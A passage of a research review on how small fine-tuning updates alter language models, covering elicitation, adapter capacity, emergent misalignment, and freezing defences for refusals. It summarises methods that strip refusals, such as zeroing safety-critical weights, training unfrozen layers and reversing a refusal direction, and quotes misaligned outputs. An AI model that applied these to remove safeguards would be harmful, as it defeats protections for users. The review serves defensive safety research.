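In most Tina runs, the best checkpoint came just before the reward for correct formatting became unstable, while the reward for correct answers showed no such turning point. Wang and colleagues infer that LoRA mainly teaches the model the format of good reasoning and leaves its knowledge unchanged. The timing suggests this but doesn't rule out that the model also learned something else.

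Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that Qwen saw the test problems, or very similar ones, during pretraining. Qwen typically needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) used Llama for its GSM8K and MATH experiments because Qwen's technical reports describe pretraining data that improves its mathematics. Rank-1 LoRA still matched full RL on both benchmarks. Exposure to the problems may therefore explain why Qwen needs so few parameters, but not why RL needs little capacity in general.

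The tiny updates themselves can't have memorised the answers, by the counting argument described earlier. If fine-tuning trains only 13 numbers of 16 bits each on 7,500 problems, then with 95% confidence the model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at most about 10 percentage points below its accuracy on the training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain guarantees of this type. These guarantees rule out memorisation during fine-tuning but not during pretraining. For a safety limit, it hardly matters whether an update brings out a memorised answer or a skill, because either can do as much harm as the other.

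However, *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that training too few parameters limits how much a model can improve. The study compared more than a dozen methods on the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The model scored 40.5% before this training, 44.9% after full training and 42.5% with rank-32 LoRA. It scored 40.7% with VeRA, which trains only scaling vectors around frozen random matrices, and 22.3% with (IA)³.

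(IA)³ had enough capacity to match the untrained model's 40.5%, since leaving all its scales at 1 reproduces that model, so its lower score must come from a problem in training. The main comparison used one learning rate for every method, whereas Morris and colleagues searched for a suitable one at each size. DoRA scored 46.6%, beating full training, which can express everything DoRA can. The ranking seems to reflect how easily each method trains at least as much as what it can represent. This model may also have had little ability left to bring out, since it had already learned R1's style of reasoning and full RL added only 4.4 points.

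### Why imitation needs more room

One explanation for the difference between RL and SFT is that RL has less information to absorb. SFT trains the model to fit every token of the given answer, including incidental choices of wording. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical training text contains roughly one bit of information per token. In GRPO-type RL, the update from one answer is a direction multiplied by a score. The direction depends only on the model and its own answer, so any information about the task must come from the score, which carries at most one bit if it only marks the answer right or wrong.

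By this count, the GSM8K runs gave the model at most 90,000 bits, from 7,500 problems with four answers each over three passes. Thinking Machines Lab's MATH runs gave at most 320,000 bits. By comparison, rank-1 LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters.

Morris and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause. The SFT answers came from outside the model, so SFT had to move the model towards someone else's way of writing, while RL used answers the model had written itself. SFT on the model's own correct answers would separate this cause from the effect of who wrote the answers, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that it might give different results.

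Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, directly measured how much information an adapter stores. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on a 500-million-parameter model with SFT and with GRPO. The task was to read a field from a personnel record in the prompt, but some training questions asked for secret codes that appeared only in the answers. The model learned the task perfectly with both methods. With SFT, the adapter stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of the information in the eight-digit codes, but with GRPO it stored none.

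GRPO never shows the model the correct answer and can reward the model only when it happens to produce that answer. In 1,536 attempts at a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, the model was right at most ten times. It never got an eight-digit code right.

Despite the one-bit limit, RL still stores some information about its training examples. On three-digit addition, where both methods ended at about 94% accuracy, Tan and colleagues found that SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and GRPO about 57. The untrained model already got most of these sums right, so GRPO kept rewarding answers the model had produced itself, and the model partly memorised them. RL works reasonably well for reinforcing content a model already sometimes writes, but poorly for inserting content it would never write.

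### Where low rank does bind

Limits on rank matter much more when the training data contains a lot that is new to the model. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) showed this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. Full training reached 26.3% on programming tests. LoRA at rank 256, the highest they tried, reached 22.4%, about what full training had achieved after 4 billion tokens. After similar training on mathematical web pages, full training scored 29.3% on GSM8K and LoRA scored 20.3%.

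Smaller datasets needed smaller updates. With 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7% after four passes, while rank 256 matched the 49.7% of full training. On mathematics questions, rank 64 came within 2 points of full training. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the mathematics questions were closer to what the model already knew.

These results fit measurements of how much an adapter can hold. Tan and colleagues trained adapters to memorise random tokens, which a model can't predict without storing them. LoRA stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with almost 4 for full fine-tuning of the same small model. At those rates, a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, with about 40 million parameters, would hold 80 to 136 million bits. If we count one bit per token, the programming questions contain about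 73 million bits, which is close to that limit. A rank-256 adapter would hold perhaps 2 billion bits, far fewer than the 20 billion in the Python data. This is only a rough check, because one bit per token overstates what a model has to learn to do well on a test.

An adapter that runs out of capacity keeps learning, but more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on two large supervised fine-tuning datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. Low-rank adapters at first improved as fast as full fine-tuning, then fell behind, and those with lower ranks fell behind sooner.

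The position of the parameters also affects how much information they store. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of about the same size on attention layers, and over four times as much in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Prompt tuning stored only 0.19 bits per parameter. These results come from one training procedure, so an attacker with a better one could store more.

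In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught 8-billion-parameter models material closer to ordinary facts: invented phone numbers and false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". They used LoRA ranks from 2 to 1,024 and between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of data. At each rank, recall held steady up to a certain amount of data and then dropped sharply. That amount was larger at higher ranks.

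These drops probably reflect too little training rather than a firm limit on what the adapters can store. Even a rank-2 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 5 or 6 million parameters, enough to store at least 10 million bits at Tan and colleagues' rate, while 20,000 tokens from Llama's vocabulary contain at most about 340,000 bits. Back and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps, and Tan and colleagues for up to 256,000. This difference may also explain why the two studies disagree about efficiency. Back and colleagues found that low ranks such as 4 stored the most per parameter, whereas in Tan and colleagues' longer runs, storage per parameter rose with rank.

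### What a size limit can promise

A cap on the size of an update can limit how much new content someone adds to a model if it is far stricter than usual. Ordinary LoRA allows far too much. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model can hold about 10 megabytes, far more than most written instructions would need.

A cap of 196 parameters would limit an update to 392 bytes at 16 bits per parameter. At the measured rate, the update would store only 50 to 80 bytes, about one sentence, though nobody has measured the rate for updates this small. Yet training 196 parameters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 87% of the gain that full RL achieved on mathematics. Training 13 parameters, which would store less than two random eight-digit numbers at the measured rate, still gave two-thirds of the gain. A cap low enough to keep out a page of new instructions can therefore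 allow most of the effect of elicitation.

Allowing only RL might also keep new content out, since GRPO stored none of the planted secrets. But the one-bit argument covers only right-or-wrong rewards. A user who could define a finer reward, such as credit for each correct digit, could lead the model to a secret step by step.

How much protection a cap gives therefore depends mainly on what the starting model already knows. All the elicitation results above come from tests with checkable answers, nearly all of them in mathematics. Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing. A defender relying on a cap would have to test separately what the model can already do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities.

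## How small an update can change a model's dispositions

Making a model hostile or getting it to drop its refusals doesn't necessarily require new knowledge, so a small update might be enough. The best-studied change of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

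Most researchers measure the effect with a few open-ended questions, often the same eight, none of which mentions code. They sample many answers, have another language model score each one, and count those that are coherent but clearly at odds with human values. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put the original results at roughly 20% of answers for GPT-4o and 4.7% for an open 32-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen family. These rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, so comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

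### One rank-1 adapter

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) showed that training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on a narrow set of harmful advice, for example about money or health, can produce emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Depending on which matrix it modifies, such an adapter contains between about 6,000 and 19,000 numbers, while the model has nearly 15 billion. TinyLoRA needed only 13 numbers to improve mathematics scores, so the minimum for emergent misalignment could be lower.

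In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues re-examined this result by comparing a rank-1 adapter with rank-32 adapters on all the main matrices of the same model. The rank-32 adapters had about 138 million trained parameters in total. Each model was trained in three consecutive phases, using financial advice that was either bad, then good, then bad again, or good, then bad, then good again. Both set-ups produced emergent misalignment, although the larger had at least 7,000 times as many trained parameters. The set-ups also differed in learning rate and in where the adapters were placed, so differences between their misalignment rates would be weak evidence about the effect of rank.

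Many of the results after the first phase were unstable. Training on about 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again after realigning it, so its apparent resistance came from the data, not the adapter.

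Turner and colleagues had also reported that the adapter's direction turns abruptly as the behaviour changes. Rao and colleagues saw one sudden turn in the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour and did not recur in the later phases. Someone monitoring fine-tuning for such a turn could therefore miss the misalignment.

The experiments showed no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a set of openly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mainly means giving harmful answers to innocent questions, so a model can have it and still refuse most of the requests it refused before. Evidence about emergent misalignment therefore doesn't necessarily apply to refusal, or vice versa.

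A bias-only update can also be enough to cause misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt added fixed vectors to the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at five late layers, which is equivalent to changing 25,600 bias values. They derived the vectors from the unmodified model's activations, without any harmful fine-tuning. On the eight usual questions, 11.5% of answers were misaligned, compared with none when they added random vectors of the same size. The rate was 2.9% on twenty other questions. The model evidently had a direction for this behaviour before any harmful fine-tuning, much as the steering vectors for mathematics drew on existing abilities.

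### Why a narrow disposition is harder to learn

A model trained on bad financial advice can learn a disposition that extends beyond financial advice. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that this general disposition is easier to learn than one limited to financial advice. In their experiments, the general solution was more stable than the narrow one and reached a lower training loss.

One possible reason is that a narrow disposition needs a condition. A rank-1 update can be written as ΔW = abᵀ, and it changes the layer's output by

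ΔWx = (b·x)a.

If the output vector a of a rank-1 update pushes the model towards bad advice, the input vector b determines when. For a narrow disposition, b has to respond to financial questions and little else, while for a general one it can respond to anything that most inputs share. Both versions use the same number of parameters, so rank 1 does not rule out the narrow one, but it leaves only one input direction per matrix for distinguishing financial questions from other inputs. A bias-only update has no b, so any narrowing has to come from later layers.

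This suggests that restricting updates for safety might push training towards the broad shifts it was meant to prevent, if a tight class of updates has little room for changes that apply only under certain conditions.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions without changing the class of updates that fine-tuning could express. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under a range of learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a run that fitted the data at least as well as another run but left the model better aligned. The differences they found were small, and shrank further when they sampled more answers. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. This fits the idea that the broad solution is the natural one, but a search over schedules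 can easily miss a narrow solution, and they didn't vary the adapters' rank.

### What happens when the capacity varies

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, once at each of four LoRA ranks and several times with full fine-tuning. They then collected 800 answers from each model to the usual eight questions. The fine-tuned models often answered in code when nobody had asked for it, so the last column counts only coherent answers in prose.

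| Update | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---:|---:|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The most restricted class of updates produced the most misalignment. Four more runs each of rank-32 LoRA and full fine-tuning confirmed the gap between them, with misalignment rates of 3.4% and 0.3% respectively. However, one of the five rank-32 runs produced almost no misalignment.

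Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so training instead lowers the loss by strengthening a harmful persona that the model already contains. With enough capacity, the model can learn the narrow task directly, without relying on the persona.

The trend with rank has another possible explanation. At a given learning rate, a higher-rank adapter also gets further in training. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated ranks 1 and 64 at a lower and a higher learning rate, their prediction that rank 1 would always be worse failed at the lowest rate. Sorting the six runs by how well they fitted the training data gives a clearer picture:

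| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Low | 0.254 | 0.0% |
| 1 | Middle | 0.198 | 15.8% |
| 1 | High | 0.179 | 19.6% |
| 64 | Low | 0.155 | 8.1% |
| 64 | Middle | 0.145 | 3.1% |
| 64 | High | 0.142 | 1.7% |

Misalignment rises and then falls as the fit improves, with no obvious break between the two ranks. Rank 1 may therefore look worse mainly because its runs stopped near the peak. Drake and Eberstadt describe the trend as a combined dose effect of rank and learning rate.

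Their evidence that higher ranks learn the narrow task better is also weak. Insecure code made up 5.4% of all answers at rank 64 and 1.4% at rank 1, but the difference is because the rank-64 model wrote much more code. Among the coherent code answers, about 10% were insecure at both ranks.

However, fit to the training data doesn't explain the result for full fine-tuning. Its final loss was about 0.20, close to that of the rank-1 run with 15.8% misalignment, but its misalignment rate stayed at or below 0.75% at every checkpoint. So the method of updating seems to affect misalignment here in some way that the training loss doesn't capture.

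It is doubtful how far this extends to other cases. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models of the same family, training on insecure code produced at most about 2% misalignment at any rank, with no peak at rank 1. The kind of data matters even more. When the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on openly bad medical advice, 25% of its answers were misaligned with LoRA and 22% with full fine-tuning, so the extra capacity of full fine-tuning gave little protection. Soligo and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by full fine-tuning on overtly harmful text in two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters.

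Limiting the size of the update had a different effect from limiting its rank. Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning on insecure code with increasingly strong penalties on distance from the original weights. As the penalty increased, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, while broad misalignment stayed at about 1% or less throughout. With this dataset, at least, a tighter distance limit mostly stopped the model from learning the task.

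A small change to the data can also produce very different results within the same low-rank class. In one set of rank-32 runs, an added instruction presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise the user had asked for. The misalignment rate dropped from about 5% to 0 out of 800 answers in each of three runs. The class must therefore contain solutions that fit this kind of data without the broad shift. The models also learned less of the narrow habit of writing insecure code, which fell from about 27% to 10% of their code on coding tests.

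Together, these results support the worry about tight classes for one model and one kind of data. They matter most in the accident setting. If a company's training data contained flawed code that nobody had noticed, choosing rank 1 as a precaution could conceivably leave it with a worse model than full fine-tuning would have.

Restricting the training method instead of the update can still let a model pick up a disposition, even if the model trains only on its own answers. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a student model write its own answers to harmless prompts, while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each token. The student still became misaligned, and more so than when it imitated answers that the teacher had written. A company that inspected only the training text would have seen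 nothing written by the teacher. However, a score for every token carries far more information than one mark per answer, so this doesn't show that ordinary reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong rewards, which seemed to keep planted secrets out of a model, would also pass on misalignment.

### Small updates that add refusals

Low-rank training can also make models safer. Teaching a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the safety tax. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but less accurate. LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept most of their accuracy in mathematics, science and programming.

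In the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and accuracy on a mathematics test and one of the best on a science test. Adapting one feed-forward matrix in each of 16 middle layers, out of 48, worked about as well on those tests as adapting all the layers. This trains about 303,000 numbers, or 0.002% of the model. The safety tests used plain harmful requests, without the disguises (jailbreaks) people use to get around refusals.

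To explain this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a linear model that already performs a base task perfectly and then learns a second task, which needs an update of rank s. They assume that the two tasks use perpendicular input directions and that the noise is small. If the adapter's rank r is at least s, then, apart from a small remainder,

loss on the base task ≤ C(r − s)/D.

C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and D measures how many directions the base task spreads over. D is the sum of the squared singular values of the base task's matrix, divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, if refusing needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 5, the bound is 4% of C when D = 100. When D = 2, the bound is twice C and guarantees nothing. By this account, LoRA preserves reasoning because refusal is simple and reasoning is complex.

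The theory predicts that LoRA should work less well when the ability to be preserved is simpler. Consistent with this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off for a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested on following instructions. However, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports good results from LoRA with three ordinary instruction-following models. Mou, Zhou and colleagues trained each model only on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, then measured how often other jailbreaks succeeded and how many mathematics problems the model solved.

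| Model | Jailbreak success: before | Full | LoRA | Mathematics: before | Full | LoRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05% | 0.05% | 7.80% | 71.2% | 60.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30% | 0.05% | 0.45% | 45.8% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70% | 0.00% | 7.15% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 12.6% |

The failure in the 1.5-billion-parameter model may thus be due more to its size or training data than to a lack of reasoning. Nobody measured D for any of these models, so the theory is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of their behavior.

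Full fine-tuning stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but partly because the models also refused harmless requests. Llama's score on the MMLU exam fell from 54.5% to 9.3% after full fine-tuning, but only to 53.5% after LoRA. The greater freedom of full fine-tuning was a disadvantage here because it could change much more than the refusals.

### Whether the same class can remove refusals

Suppose a rank-1 update ΔW turns a compliant model W into one that refuses, W′ = W + ΔW. Then

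W = W′ − ΔW,

and −ΔW also has rank 1. It has the same size as ΔW and touches the same layers. A second rank-1 adapter can therefore undo the first one exactly and give back the compliant model with all its abilities. The same goes for limits on distance, for bias-only updates and for rotations, where Rᵀ reverses R. Rescaling is a partial exception, because once a scale has reached zero, no later multiplication can bring it back.

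An attacker who has never seen the original weights doesn't know ΔW, but doesn't need to reverse it exactly. Any permitted update that weakens the refusals enough will work. Earlier studies that Domingues and colleagues cite found that LoRA training can weaken refusals, and that small amounts of data can be enough.

The experiments on emergent misalignment also show dispositions moving in both directions. Askin and colleagues trained models on bad answers to one kind of task in one subject, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts, which made the models misaligned. They then trained the models on good answers, using adapters of the same kind and size. Most sets of good answers reduced misalignment to nearly zero, even when they came from a different subject and task. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, models went from bad to good and back to bad once the answers had similar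 lengths.

A class of updates that can add refusals can't always remove them. One reason is that the developer may have trained the refusals with a wider class than the one users get. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman used full fine-tuning to teach refusals, the update in most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model had a stable rank (a count of directions that gives less weight to the weak ones) of about 40 to 100. A rank-1 adapter cannot reverse such an update exactly. This may give little protection, though, because removing the refusals may not require reversing the whole update. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusals, and the reflection described earlier can reverse one direction with a rank-1 update.

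The developer can also train the refusals into layers that users are not allowed to change, so that the users' class does not contain the exact reverse of the refusal update. Experiments would be needed to show whether changes to other layers could still remove the refusals. A very small class with fixed random directions, like TinyLoRA's, will almost never contain the reverse of an update made with other directions, but it might contain a different update with a similar effect.

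Finally, even an exact reverse gives back only the knowledge that the model had before.

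## Experiments that freeze layers, neurons or coefficients

If a model's refusals depend on a small part of its weights, a fine-tuning service could freeze that part and let customers train the rest. This limit is simple to state, and repeated fine-tuning can't weaken it. But it protects the refusals only if no change to the other weights can remove them.

### Freezing single weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for the weights behind refusals in two Llama 2 chat models. They use "neuron" to mean a single entry of a weight matrix. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They classed a weight as safety-critical if it scored high on refusals of harmful requests and low on ordinary instructions.

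These weights were rare. When Wei and colleagues set fewer than 3% of the weights to zero, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped refusing almost entirely, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

They then did the reverse, freezing the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuning the model on harmless examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse after fine-tuning.

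| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped noticeably only with 10 fine-tuning examples. Even then, Wei and colleagues count it as effective only when they froze more than half of the weights, and the model still complied with nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. With 100 examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights made hardly any difference.

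The two experiments are compatible. Zeroing the weights showed that the original model needs them to refuse. Freezing them would preserve refusals only if the model kept refusing however its other weights changed. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the old mechanism. Freezing failed here even though the training data was harmless and there was no adversary.

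### Freezing a band of layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) studies safety at the level of whole layers. According to Baek's slide presentation of the paper, the researchers compared a model's internal vectors for pairs of harmless questions with its vectors for pairs of one harmless and one harmful question. A clear gap appeared between the two kinds of pair in the middle layers. To find where the safety layers begin and end, the researchers strengthened different ranges of layers and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill the process?"

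The resulting bands are narrow, covering layers 6 to 12 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layers 11 to 15 in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The defence, called SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning), freezes the band and trains everything else. In the original tests, it kept far more of the models' safety than full fine-tuning did, with similar performance on the intended tasks.

Other studies have located safety in roughly the same layers. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a different defence, reviews several of them and finds that they largely agree on the early and middle layers. *SLDR* (2026) adds that strengthening some safety-sensitive layers makes a model refuse more, while strengthening others makes it refuse less, and that earlier methods did not show which layers have which effect.

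### Freezing coefficients in a new basis

Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results of freezing single weights to the choice of coordinates. A refusal might depend on a combination of many weights, and freezing a few of them would still let the combination change. Their method, WSR-Tune, first changes the basis and then freezes coefficients in the new basis.

If H is the matrix of activations that harmful prompts and refusals produce at the input of a weight matrix W, the new basis B comes from

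HHᵀ = BΛBᵀ,

where the columns of B are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the activations vary along them. The weights in the new basis are W̃ = WB. Each entry of W̃ gets a score, which is the size of the safety loss's gradient with respect to that entry, added up over the safety examples. WSR-Tune freezes the highest-scoring entries, by default 10% of each matrix.

Suppose one row of W is (3, 1) and the first direction in B is (1, 1)/√2. Freezing the coefficient along that direction fixes the sum of the two weights at 4, but training could still change both weights, for example to (5, −1). The output for the input (1, 1) would stay at 4, while the output for (1, 0) would rise from 3 to 5. Freezing coefficients resembles the null-space projection described earlier, except that WSR-Tune can protect a direction in some rows and leave it trainable in others.

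Kim and colleagues compared the two bases on a safety-trained Llama-2-7B model. The harm score is the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Coefficients frozen | Basis | Harm score |
|---:|---|---:|
| None | Original | 53.84 |
| 10% | Original | 33.95 |
| 30% | Original | 21.44 |
| 50% | Original | 18.43 |
| 10% | New | 14.67 |

Freezing 10% in the new basis worked better than freezing 50% in the original one. On the official chat version of the same model, the change of basis mattered less. The harm score was 20.78 with nothing frozen, 9.17 with important weights frozen in the original basis and 6.90 with WSR-Tune. Accuracy on GSM8K, the task the model was learning, fell slightly, from 41.2% with nothing frozen to 40.4% with weights frozen in the original basis and 39.0% with WSR-Tune.

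I suspect part of the last step is noise. WSR-Tune also lets the user choose a basis for the outputs. This basis contains no information about safety, yet replacing it with two arbitrary alternatives raised the harm score from 6.90 to between 8.2 and 8.4. Varying the frozen share from 1% to 50% gave scores between 5.1 and 8.1, with no steady trend.

Freezing 1% of the coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%, which is also odd. Perhaps the new basis concentrates safety in very few coefficients. But the optimiser, AdamW, adjusts its step separately for each coordinate, so changing the basis alters training even if nothing is frozen. The ablation has no run in the new basis without freezing, so it can't separate the effect of freezing from the effect of changing the basis.

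The new basis isolates safety only partly. On fresh examples, the frozen coefficients accounted for 53% of the squared size of activations from safety data and 36% for mathematics problems, compared with 32% and 29% in the original basis.

WSR-Tune still did better than the older ways of choosing what to freeze. Wei and colleagues' selection methods, which Kim and colleagues adapted to the chat model, had harm scores between 15 and 16. SN-Tune, which freezes safety neurons, scored 27.18, worse than freezing nothing. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 54, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 9. Freezing at most 1% of the weights should hardly make a model less safe, so some other difference between the training set-ups probably explains SN-Tune's results.

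All the fine-tuning data in these experiments was harmless: mathematics problems, medical and science questions, and news articles to classify. The tests used AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, both in its original form and rewritten by three jailbreak methods. The jailbreaks attacked the model only through its prompts. Kim and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on harmful data, or fine-tuning by a user who knew which coefficients were frozen, so none of the tests included an adaptive attack on the freezing itself. Their results support WSR-Tune in the accident setting, when the customer's data contains nothing harmful.

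### Freezing everything below the recovery point

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested freezing as a defense against harmful fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned six models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters each, using rank-16 LoRA on up to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

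They first located the damage by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and replacing the fine-tuned model's activations after one chosen layer with the original's. The remaining fine-tuned layers then finished the computation. Replacing activations early in the model changed nothing, but from a certain depth onwards, refusal abruptly returned. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, this recovery point was at about layer 15 to 17. Activations taken from a harmless prompt brought back almost no refusals, so the effect depended on what the original model had computed about the request.

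Fine-tuning had also changed the layers above the recovery point, but they still produced refusals when they received clean activations from the layers below. This suggests that the lower layers are the ones to protect. Lee and colleagues therefore froze every layer up to the recovery point and repeated the fine-tuning on the layers above. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the top of the model, to separate the effect of where the frozen layers are from the effect of training fewer weights.

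The table shows the results after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Refusal means a fluent answer that matches a list of refusal phrases. The classifier Llama-Guard separately rated whether the answers were unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before | Refusal, lower layers frozen | Unsafe, none frozen | Unsafe, lower layers frozen | Unsafe, control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
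| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Refusal practically disappeared in all six models, even in Yi, where only 8 of 48 layers could change. Full fine-tuning of Llama with the same 18 layers frozen gave the same result, so LoRA was not the cause. Ordinary training on the unfrozen layers was enough to defeat the freeze.

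Lee and colleagues also retested SPPFT with its published bands on the four models it was designed for. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, refusal rates were between 0% and 19%, down from more than 92%. They could not distinguish the published band from an equally wide band higher up in any of the four models.

Lee and colleagues say SPPFT's original evaluation used only ordinary instructions and backdoor data (examples that plant a hidden trigger), but Baek says it also used openly harmful data. If Baek is right, the two groups got different results from similar tests, and the amount or kind of harmful data may explain the difference.

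Freezing looks somewhat better under the second judge. Freezing the lower layers reduced the share of unsafe answers in every model, while the control mostly did not. In OLMo-2-13B, the share fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Across the six models, answers that were safe but contained no recognised refusal rose from 7% to 30%. These answers were fluent, and two-thirds included a legal or ethical warning. For instance, one model that was asked for a program to steal company data restated the request and called it "highly illegal and unethical". Counting only refusal phrases would miss this benefit, but most models still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests.

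### How much harmful data it takes

With less harmful data, freezing the lower layers preserved refusals well in some models. After five harmful examples, Llama still refused 91–96% of harmful requests with the lower layers frozen, compared with 0–5% with nothing frozen and 16–24% in the control. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. At 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B kept 95–98% of its refusals, while Tulu and Qwen kept roughly 20–60%. In Yi, the control protected refusals about as well as the freeze did, so the location of the freeze made no clear difference. OLMo-2-13B gave no usable result because so few examples did not reliably remove its refusals even with nothing frozen.

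Lee and colleagues then mixed harmful examples into a customer's training set of 100 ordinary examples. The table again shows how often Llama refused harmful requests after training.

| Harmful examples in the data | None frozen | Lower 18 layers frozen | Control |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

At 5%, the freeze preserved most refusals and kept unsafe answers to 8–16%, compared with 78–94% without it. The model also learned nearly as much of the intended task as with nothing frozen. This is a large benefit for the accident setting, and much of it comes from the choice of layers, since the control had almost no effect.

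Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing protects a customer whose data is a few percent harmful by accident. That may not hold for larger datasets. In a set of 100 examples, 5% is five examples, and the results for mixed sets closely match those for the same number of harmful examples alone. If the number matters more than the percentage, freezing could fail on a set of 10,000 examples that is 5% harmful, because 500 harmful examples is far more than the number at which the freeze failed. The harmless examples might dilute their effect, but every mixed experiment used 100 examples in total, so this hasn't been tested in larger sets.

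### Where the damage went

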